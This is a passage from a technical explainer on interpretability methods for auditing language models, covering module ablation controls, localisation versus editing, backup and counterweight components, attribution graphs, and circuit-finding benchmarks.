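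A hole here is a ring of linked nodes with no links across it. Some of the same researchers, in a later study by Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, define the distance between two nodes as 1 − |r|, which makes the idea easy to illustrate. Take four nodes in a ring, with correlations of 0.7 between neighbours and 0.5 across the diagonals. The distances are 0.3 and 0.5. If the analyst links all nodes closer than some threshold and gradually raises it, the ring closes at 0.3 and the diagonals fill it in at 0.5. The hole therefore has a lifetime of 0.2 and a midpoint of 0.4. Corneanu and colleagues averaged these two quantities over all the holes and fitted

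predicted gap = c₁ × lifetime + c₂ × midpoint + c₃

They found a linear relationship between the two averages and the gap across several networks and tasks, including recognising objects and facial movements. Computing the averages for VGG16, a large image classifier of the time, took about five minutes. They go too far in writing that knowing these averages is as good as knowing a network's performance on a hidden test set. Finding the values of c requires networks whose test performance is already known, and the formula may fail on a new kind of network or on data unlike the original test data.

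Another approach uses only the weights, so an auditor needs no data. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and training changes their distribution, or spectrum. In 2021, Martin and colleagues related these spectra to the quality of trained networks. But estimates of a spectrum's shape depend on the proportions of the matrix, so a long, narrow matrix and a square one are not directly comparable. A later method, FARMS, corrects for this by sampling submatrices of fixed proportions.

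Huang and colleagues compared FARMS with their small-world method for choosing which weights to delete. When they removed 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B with one standard technique, perplexity was 71 if every layer lost the same share, 65 with FARMS and 53 with the small-world method. A simple rule that deletes more from later layers, which uses neither a map nor a spectrum, gave 57, so most of the improvement didn't require a map.

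Their comparison of intact models is the closest recent counterpart to the work on image classifiers. It covers six language models on two sets of abstract reasoning puzzles, and the figures below are for the harder set. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Small-world score | Loss |
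|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 1.70 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 1.59 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 1.27 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The score ranks all six models correctly. This is unlikely to be chance, since a random ordering would be correct only once in 720 tries. But ranking the models by number of parameters gives the same order, apart from a tie between the two 8-billion models, and an auditor can usually look that number up. Huang and colleagues also tried keeping different numbers of links and picked a density that gave consistent comparisons across model families, which may make the result look better than it is. A more informative test would use many models of the same size that differ in ability.

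Their seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B are all the same size, and across them the score rises as the loss falls, though not proportionally. Between steps 30,000 and 65,000, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.81 while the loss fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. Over the next 6,000 steps, the loss fell to 0.40 while the score rose only from 0.81 to 0.85.

The ranking also fails when someone alters the models. After Huang and colleagues deleted half of each model's weights with another standard technique, Llama-3.2-3B had a small-world score of 0.84 and Qwen3-14B had 0.80. Yet the Qwen model averaged 57% on seven question-answering and reasoning tests, against 46% for the Llama model. An auditor who had learned from the intact models that a higher score means a better model would have ranked these two wrongly.

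## Testing a module map by changing the modules

A map that ranks intact models correctly can fail on altered ones, so an auditor who wants to predict the effect of a change has to test the map on changed models. The auditor usually uses the map to predict which tasks will suffer without a certain module, then removes that module and measures performance on those tasks and on others. Some maps have passed this test convincingly and others have failed it. The result depends largely on how the researchers chose the modules and whether they removed or retrained them.

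### What a fair test needs

Suppose a map assigns maths to module M, and removing M cuts a model's accuracy on maths from 80% to 50%. Removing any part of that size might do as much damage, so the auditor should compare the result with removing random modules that have the same number of neurons. The model may need M for everything it does, so the auditor should also measure accuracy on an unrelated task, such as translation. If removing random modules lowers maths accuracy by 3 points and removing M lowers translation accuracy by 3 points, the map's prediction passes both checks.

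Another possibility is that maths is more fragile than translation. Removing random modules is a weak check on this, because they may contain few neurons that matter for any task. A stronger check is to remove the module that the map assigns to translation. If translation then suffers and maths does not, fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and look for it in patients with damage to different parts of the brain.

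The random modules should come from the same layers as M and have similar average activity. The auditor also needs many of them, because an ordinary module has a 1 in 4 chance of doing more damage than all of three random modules, but only a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than all of 99. The test tasks should differ from the ones used to find the module, or the result may only show that the search worked on the data it used.

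### Zero, mean or swapped activity

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zero, average and swapped activity on one scale. They asked models to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise worded identically. If a neuron's activity is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

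A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between, where it no longer distinguishes the two. Take a neuron with an activity of 4 on the true statement, 2 on the false one, and 2.5 on average over ordinary text:

| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 3 |
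| Its average | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its value on the partner | −1 | −1 |

Setting this neuron to zero does not remove its signal. On the true statement, it produces a "false" signal three times as strong as the swap does, and on the false statement, it triples the existing signal. Setting the neuron to its average has smaller effects, but they are still opposite for the two statements, whereas the swap has the same effect on both.

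A swap is therefore best for testing whether a module carries a particular distinction. It also pushes the model toward the wrong answer, so it tends to do more damage than withholding the information. Substituting zero or the average is better for testing whether the model needs the module at all, including for whatever the two prompts have in common. If a developer plans to delete the module, zero is the realistic choice, because a deleted module adds nothing to the residual stream.

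### Language modules from a brain-imaging contrast

Neuroscientists locate a person's language regions by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison in 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, and recorded every entry of the residual stream after each layer, which gives 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B (32 layers × 4,096 entries). They defined the language module as the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences.

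The modules were tested by ablation in ten models. With the top 1% of units ablated, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With the same number of random units ablated instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating even the top 0.125%, about 160 units in a model of this size, had a large effect on three sets of language tests (0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units).

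The module clearly passes the comparison with random units, but not the one with unrelated tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. People with damaged language regions, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic. The units are also dimensions of the residual stream and may include hubs like those in the graph-probing experiments, so random units with similar activity would have been a fairer control.

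The results for reasoning and social understanding were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the top 1% of units had the expected effect on reasoning in three of ten models and on social understanding in four of ten.

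A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. It tested 16 models of 3 to 90 billion parameters, some of which also accept images, on three social and three mathematical benchmarks. Removing the most active 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active 1%. On one maths benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the units chosen for maths also hurt social reasoning more than removing those chosen for social reasoning.

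Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the contrasts were too narrow, since the maths contrast used only addition and subtraction. The method has worked better for grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located units for 67 features of English grammar in seven models and found that the models' performance depended on those units.

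### Modules chosen by their effects

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, they used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron and kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

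The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. At those rates, two sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 460 neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random sets would share only about two, so the domains are distinct but far from completely separate.

Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Grouping them by the prompts' wording reached at most 0.39, so shared vocabulary does not explain most of the pattern.

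Han and colleagues then tested the top neurons for one task by running the model on a different task and setting those neurons to the values they had on that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Source of the neurons | Tasks in the domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
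|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Some of the formal reasoning tasks are closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant.

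The study used neurons from other domains as controls, rather than random neurons. This is a demanding comparison because each control set has the same number of neurons and is very important for some task. It also showed a double dissociation for most of the domains, which AlKhamissi and colleagues did not show for their language units.

The size of the losses depends on the method. In Qwen2.5-32B, the same-domain loss for formal reasoning was 32.9 points when the module's activity was swapped, 8.0 when it was replaced with the average and 6.2 when it was set to zero. For social reasoning, the losses were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points. Losses were larger within domains than across them with all three methods, so that pattern is fairly robust, but the 32.9-point loss is specific to swapping and doesn't describe the effect of removing the module in general.

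The size of the module matters too. In the same model, the loss within domains was 9 times the loss across them with the top 0.1% of neurons, but 2.6 times with the top 5% (43.0 points against 16.6). If a map divides a network into ten equal modules, each contains 10% of the neurons, so the modules may separate the domains even less.

Han and colleagues also computed the overlaps for the smallest GPT-2, which does well on the language tasks but fails at reasoning. Language was still distinct from the other domains, but without it, overlap was only 1.57 times as high within domains as across them, a barely significant difference. They conclude that the separation in large models comes from solving the tasks and not from the datasets. That is plausible, although GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so there was little difference for attribution patching to measure.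 They did not repeat the removals in GPT-2.

### Retraining a module the map has located

Removing a module tests whether a model uses it. Developers often want to change what the model does instead, and a map seems to show which part to retrain. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

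For each fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, the researchers added noise to the words for the subject until the model could no longer give the answer. They then restored the activity of five adjacent MLP layers. The share of the answer's probability that came back, known as the tracing effect, indicates how much of the fact those layers carry. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method, to insert a false answer at various layers.

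Edits did not work best where tracing effects were large, so the layers that carry a fact were not the best place to change it. With ROME, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer but the last, which left the tracing effect little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the combinations, the layer alone accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

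A later experiment with much larger modules also found no clear benefit from choosing which modules to retrain. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* defines a module as a single weight matrix, of which Llama 2 has seven per layer. The researchers had ChatGPT list which of 53 skills each question in 174 datasets required. They pruned the model separately for each dataset, recorded how much of each matrix remained, and combined the two sets of results to link skills to matrices.

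Community detection grouped the skills that relied on the same matrices. These groups matched four categories from psychology (memory, executive function, language and social cognition) about as well as random groups would, with adjusted Rand indexes between −0.05 and 0.08. The skill labels may partly explain the poor match, because they included echoic memory, the brief memory for sounds, which a written question can hardly require.

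The researchers also grouped the matrices into communities and fine-tuned one community at a time on datasets that matched its skills. This changed the weights more than tuning a random set of the same size did, but accuracy was not clearly better. Tuning every matrix worked best. The random sets consisted of matrices of the same type from one or two layers away, which may well have had similar abilities, so this was a hard control to beat.

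### Why the results differ

How researchers choose the modules explains part of the disagreement. The contrast method finds units whose activity differs between conditions, whether or not the model's answer depends on them. Attribution patching also accounts for how sensitive the answer is to each neuron, which probably explains why Han and colleagues found reasoning modules where the contrast method mostly failed. Their modules were also very small, whereas each weight matrix in Llama 2 contains millions of weights. In Qwen2.5-32B, the separation between domains had already faded when the modules grew to 5% of the neurons.

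The choice of contrast matters even for language. Sentences differ from non-words in almost everything a reader needs, so removing the units that respond to sentences disables the model. Han and colleagues mostly used contrasts such as singular against plural, and swapping activity leaves the rest of the sentence's processing largely intact, so the language neurons they identified had little effect on reasoning.

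Removing a module and retraining it are also different tests. Suppose a model's preference for one answer over another is the sum of the contributions of two modules, A = 3 and B = 0. Removing A eliminates the preference and removing B does nothing, so a correct map assigns the behaviour to A. But a developer who wants to reverse the preference to −1 can change either A from 3 to −1 or B from 0 to −4. Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in GPT-J, with an edit at one layer overriding what other layers contribute.

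Successfully editing a module is poor evidence that the model was using that module before the edit. A map that accurately predicts the effects of removing modules may not help in choosing which ones to retrain. An auditor who needs to predict the effects of fine-tuning has to test the map on fine-tuned models.

### Backups and counterweights

In the sum above, B stays at 0 when A disappears. In a real network, B may change to compensate for the loss of A, as in the hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found such compensation between attention layers even in models trained without dropout. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, so it would be an obvious cause of backups of this kind.

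Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for removed ones in a well-known circuit in the smallest GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for this prediction, and the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

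To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each of the other heads, first from the intact model and then after removing the main heads. Backups are the heads whose effect grows. Scoring heads by this growth ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. The score no longer found the backups when the researchers instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, so it depends on which heads are missing as well as how badly the model is damaged. The method's main limitation is that the analyst must already know the main heads.

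Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that some neurons and heads always counteract the main signal, in proportion to its strength, and that no part switches on. Suppose the main neuron contributes 4 to the right answer and one of these counterweights contributes −1, for a total of 3. Removing the main signal also removes the −1, so the total falls by 3 instead of 4, as if another part had made up for a quarter of the loss.

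They tested this by varying the dose given to one or two neurons that carried over half of the true-or-false signal in each of four models. If a later part is a counterweight, its contribution to the answer should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, "own" is the part's contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is negative. A part that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. In the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

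The distinction matters to an auditor because counterweights are active in the intact model, and their strength can be partly predicted from the weights. Coupling tended to be stronger when a later part's input direction aligned more closely with the main neuron's output direction (a rank correlation of 0.73). By contrast, Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part until the main part fails.

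An experiment on Pythia-410M suggests that self-repair has causes other than counterweights, which Ahmad and colleagues argue are the only explanation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. The response of the backup heads grew, while other heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, as counterweights should, but the backup heads did not, so the loss of a direct signal alone does not trigger them.

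### Removing modules together

Removing one module at a time can badly underestimate modules that back each other up. It can also overestimate modules that depend on each other. The following invented accuracies illustrate both cases on a task with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%:

| Modules left in the model | A and B are backups | A and B are partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% |
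| Only A | 85% | 25% |
| Only B | 85% | 25% |
| Neither | 25% | 25% |

If A and B are backups, removing either one alone lowers the score by 5 points. Adding the two effects gives a predicted loss of 10 points for removing both, but the actual loss is 65. If they are partners, removing either one alone lowers the score by 65 points. The two effects add up to 130, but the actual loss from removing both is again 65.

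The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total loss fairly between the modules. It averages a module's effect over every order in which the modules could be removed. With v for accuracy and two modules, A's value is

φ_A = ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)] + ½ [v(A) − v(none)]

When A and B are backups for each other, A's Shapley value is ½ (90 − 85) + ½ (85 − 25) = 32.5 points. B has the same value, and together they account for the 65 points lost when both are removed. A module that didn't affect accuracy in any combination would have a value of zero, so the Shapley value separates backups from irrelevant modules. Single removals barely separate them here, because removing either backup alone lowers accuracy by only 5 points.

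It does not separate backups from partners, however. For partners the value is ½ (90 − 25) + ½ (25 − 25), which is also 32.5. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs the interaction:

I = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction is −55 for the backups and +65 for the partners. A negative interaction means that the modules can replace each other, and a positive one means that they depend on each other. If the behaviour were refusing harmful requests, backups would be reassuring, since damage to one module would leave refusals mostly intact. With partners, damage to either module could stop the refusals.

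Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as modules are added, because 10 modules have 1,024 possible combinations and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Researchers can estimate the values by sampling random orders of removal, but 200 orders of 50 modules still require about 10,000 altered versions of the model, each tested on the whole set of tasks. Many of these versions lack most of their modules and produce nonsense, so the values partly reflect how modules affect networks too damaged to use.

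Removing each module alone and then in pairs is usually more sensible for an audit. Fifty modules form 1,225 pairs. If that is too many, the auditor can remove the module that matters most according to the map, keep it out, and test removing each of the other 49 in turn, much as Gong and colleagues did with heads. Testing pairs can still miss a larger group of backups. In the GPT-2 circuit, removing three heads at once had little effect while the other eight remained.

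## Tracing a circuit and checking the trace

Removing modules one or two at a time shows which ones a behaviour depends on, but not the steps the model takes to reach its answer. Circuit tracing aims to recover those steps. Ameisen and colleagues introduced a method for this, the attribution graph, which covers one output on one prompt. An attribution graph is much more specific than a module-level map, but it describes a trained stand-in for the model, so researchers have to check each account in the model itself.

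### A stand-in with readable features

Because many neurons mix several concepts, the researchers first train a transcoder to imitate the MLPs, using a very large set of features of which only a few are active on any token. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstructed output of the third MLP, for example, is

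ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁ is the list of feature activities at layer 1, W₁₃ holds the weights from those features to the third MLP's output, and so on. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstructed and real outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

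To trace a prompt, the researchers substitute the features for the MLPs and make two adjustments. They add back whatever the reconstruction got wrong as error nodes, which restore the model's exact output but have no interpretation. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each position) and some rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The link from one feature to another is

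A = a × w

where a is the source's activity and w is the effective weight, added up over all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A route that passes through a third feature appears as two separate links.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers labelled the active features by looking at other texts that activate them, then grouped features with similar roles. The groups included Dallas, Texas, "capital", "say a capital" (features that promote the names of capitals) and "say Austin".

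The numbers below are invented to show how the links combine. Each group stands for a single feature whose activity equals the sum of its inputs.

| Link | Activity × weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 | 80% |
| Error → Texas | 1.2 | 20% |
| "capital" → "say a capital" | 4.5 × 0.8 = 3.6 | 90% |
| Error → "say a capital" | 0.4 | 10% |
| Texas → "say Austin" | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 50% |
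| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 20% |
| Dallas → "say Austin" | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 10% |
| Error → "say Austin" | 1.2 | 20% |

Dallas directly supplies only 10% of the input to "say Austin". But it also supplies 80% of the input to Texas, which supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", so Dallas's total influence on "say Austin" is 10% + 80% × 50% = 50%. The graph predicts that setting Dallas to zero would cut Texas from 6 to 1.2 and "say Austin" from 6 to 3.

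A real graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. The pruning algorithm computes each node's influence on the output over all paths, as in the example, and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. The researchers group the surviving features by hand, because no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried produced all the groupings they needed.

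In the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, although it also uses a shortcut.

### What each intervention changed

They tested this in the original model by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

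The researchers then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, because general damage could easily stop the model from answering "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the one city that the graph predicts. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally.

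The suppression experiments confirm the direction of the effects better than their size, because the researchers set features to negative multiples of their normal activity instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting them to zero is often too weak to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. A negative value adds an opposing signal, so the experiment does not directly test a prediction such as the fall from 6 to 3.

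The intervention also guarantees some of the results in advance. It holds the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effect on a feature before that layer must agree with the graph's direct link. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

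### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer research model with its largest transcoder and left out the error nodes. They tested it on prompts that the original model had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

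Error nodes hide this gap by restoring the right output, so each graph needs a measure of how much they contribute. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the Dallas table, it is 10% + 40% + 18% = 68%, assuming the Dallas and "capital" features depend only on tokens. One example graph from the 18-layer model scored 61%.

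The graph can fail altogether on unusual prompts. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who will often want to explain how a model responds to such prompts.

Freezing attention removes another part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show why an attention head attended to that token, which is what the induction circuit determines. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model picked option B because something marked it as correct, but not how the model identified the correct option.

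Features that stay inactive can matter too. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and the names of people it recognises suppress those features. An auditor would need to know why they were inactive to explain a confident false answer, but the graph includes only active features by default. Lindsey and colleagues found the inactive features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

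An accurate reconstruction may still compute the output differently from the model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1. This makes its graphs easier to read (in one comparison, the average path had 2.3 links instead of 3.7), but it may hide steps the model takes.

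Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect, which is good enough for choosing what to test. In another experiment, they made the same change to the model and its stand-in. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps need more checking than short ones.

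The pruning threshold also affects the story. These figures come from the graph for one prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still explains. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it readable in one sitting but raises the unexplained share of that input from 13% to 42%. An auditor should repeat the analysis at several thresholds and report only the steps that appear at every one.

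### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes what the model computed on one prompt, and the model may compute differently on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In a study of rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku activated features for the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the second line, so it had planned the ending. They found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder sometimes misses the planned word.

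Researchers can also use the transcoder's weights alone to compute links between features that hold for every prompt. Many pairs of features with large weights between them are never active together, so those links have no effect. Weighting each link by how often its features are active together removes many of these, but the ranking then depends heavily on co-activation, so it has the same problems as functional links in a module-level map.

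Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and they stress that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. An auditor who traces a single troubling answer probably won't get a good explanation.

### A replication on a known circuit

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the AI company Goodfire, tested whether the method would recover a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the smallest GPT-2. The transcoder matched the model's next token 59% of the time, similar to the original result. Goodfire then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had already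 found MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

The trace revealed features with a similar role. Many were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, including dates, prices and percentages. But the features depended on the starting year in a different way from the neurons. The neurons' effects shifted with the starting year, whereas one of the most influential features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

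Goodfire considers this a successful replication, and it is good evidence that an outside team can use the method to find relevant features. It also shows that a transcoder can split one general mechanism into many narrow pieces. Someone who knew only the feature for starting years 6 to 14 might think the model had memorised a special case. Goodfire chose the features using one prompt but studied them on about 100 starting years. An auditor would need to vary the prompt in the same way to avoid this mistake.

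### Necessity, sufficiency and causal scrubbing

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the researcher replaces everything outside it. Neither test is enough alone, since an early layer can be necessary for all coherent output and the whole network is trivially sufficient. Researchers look for a small circuit that passes both tests. Barez and colleagues observe that circuits rarely do, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. Backup components are one reason for this shortfall.

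A circuit can pass both tests even if the researcher has misunderstood how it works. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation as well as the list of parts. Suppose a researcher claims that one neuron tells the model whether a piece of text opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and that another neuron is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing imposes two conditions:

1. Values that mean the same thing must be interchangeable. The researcher can copy the first neuron's activity from any other text with a double quotation mark, and the model should still close the quotation correctly.
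2. Irrelevant parts can take any value they normally have. The researcher can copy the second neuron's activity from a random text without affecting the answer.

If the first neuron also carried the length of the text, and the model used that information, the first swap would reveal this but an ordinary sufficiency test would not. Sufficiency tests of that kind do not change the neurons inside the circuit.

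### Benchmarks for finding circuits

Researchers used to score circuits in different ways, which made methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with four kinds of task: identifying who received an object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the model's components or the links between them, and the benchmark tests circuits of several sizes built from the top of the ranking. It gives everything outside the circuit the activity it has on a second prompt with a different answer, and computes

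faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the preference for the right answer over the other prompt's answer, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. If the preference is 3 in the full network, −3 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83.

One of the benchmark's two scores averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so zero is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition in which three teams entered eight methods. On the task of identifying who received an object, a random ranking of GPT-2's links scored 0.75, attribution patching scored 0.03 and the best entries scored 0.02. For Llama on the harder science questions, the random score was 0.74 and the best was 0.18.

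The scores near zero are less impressive than they look, because each is an average over the share of links kept, and large circuits dominate it. Circuits that keep 50% to 100% of the links have half the weight in the average. A method would score about 0.01 even if its circuits reproduced nothing with up to 1% of the links and everything with 2% or more. But a person could hope to read only the smallest circuits, so an auditor should check faithfulness at the circuit size they intend to use.

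The other score is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. The best entry reached 2.43 for GPT-2 on the same task, meaning its circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model does. Circuits can do this by omitting parts that work against the answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what supports a behaviour, but they would badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know how strong the behaviour is in the full model.

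Arad and colleagues attribute much of the progress to two simple ideas. One team averaged the rankings from several methods. Another recomputed each link's effect on many resamples of the data and discarded links that helped on some samples and hurt on others. Neither idea works in every case. The second team's method had one of the best distance scores (lower is better) on most tasks, but it scored 0.45 for Llama on the simple multiple-choice questions, where attribution patching scored 0.09.

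High faithfulness does not guarantee that a circuit has the right links either. The benchmark includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a link in that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of locating a concept inside a model, and found that features from sparse autoencoders, an older dictionary method, were no better than the plain entries of the model's activity. They did not test transcoders, but the result is a reason to check whether features improve on simpler units for a given task.

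### Models trained to have small circuits

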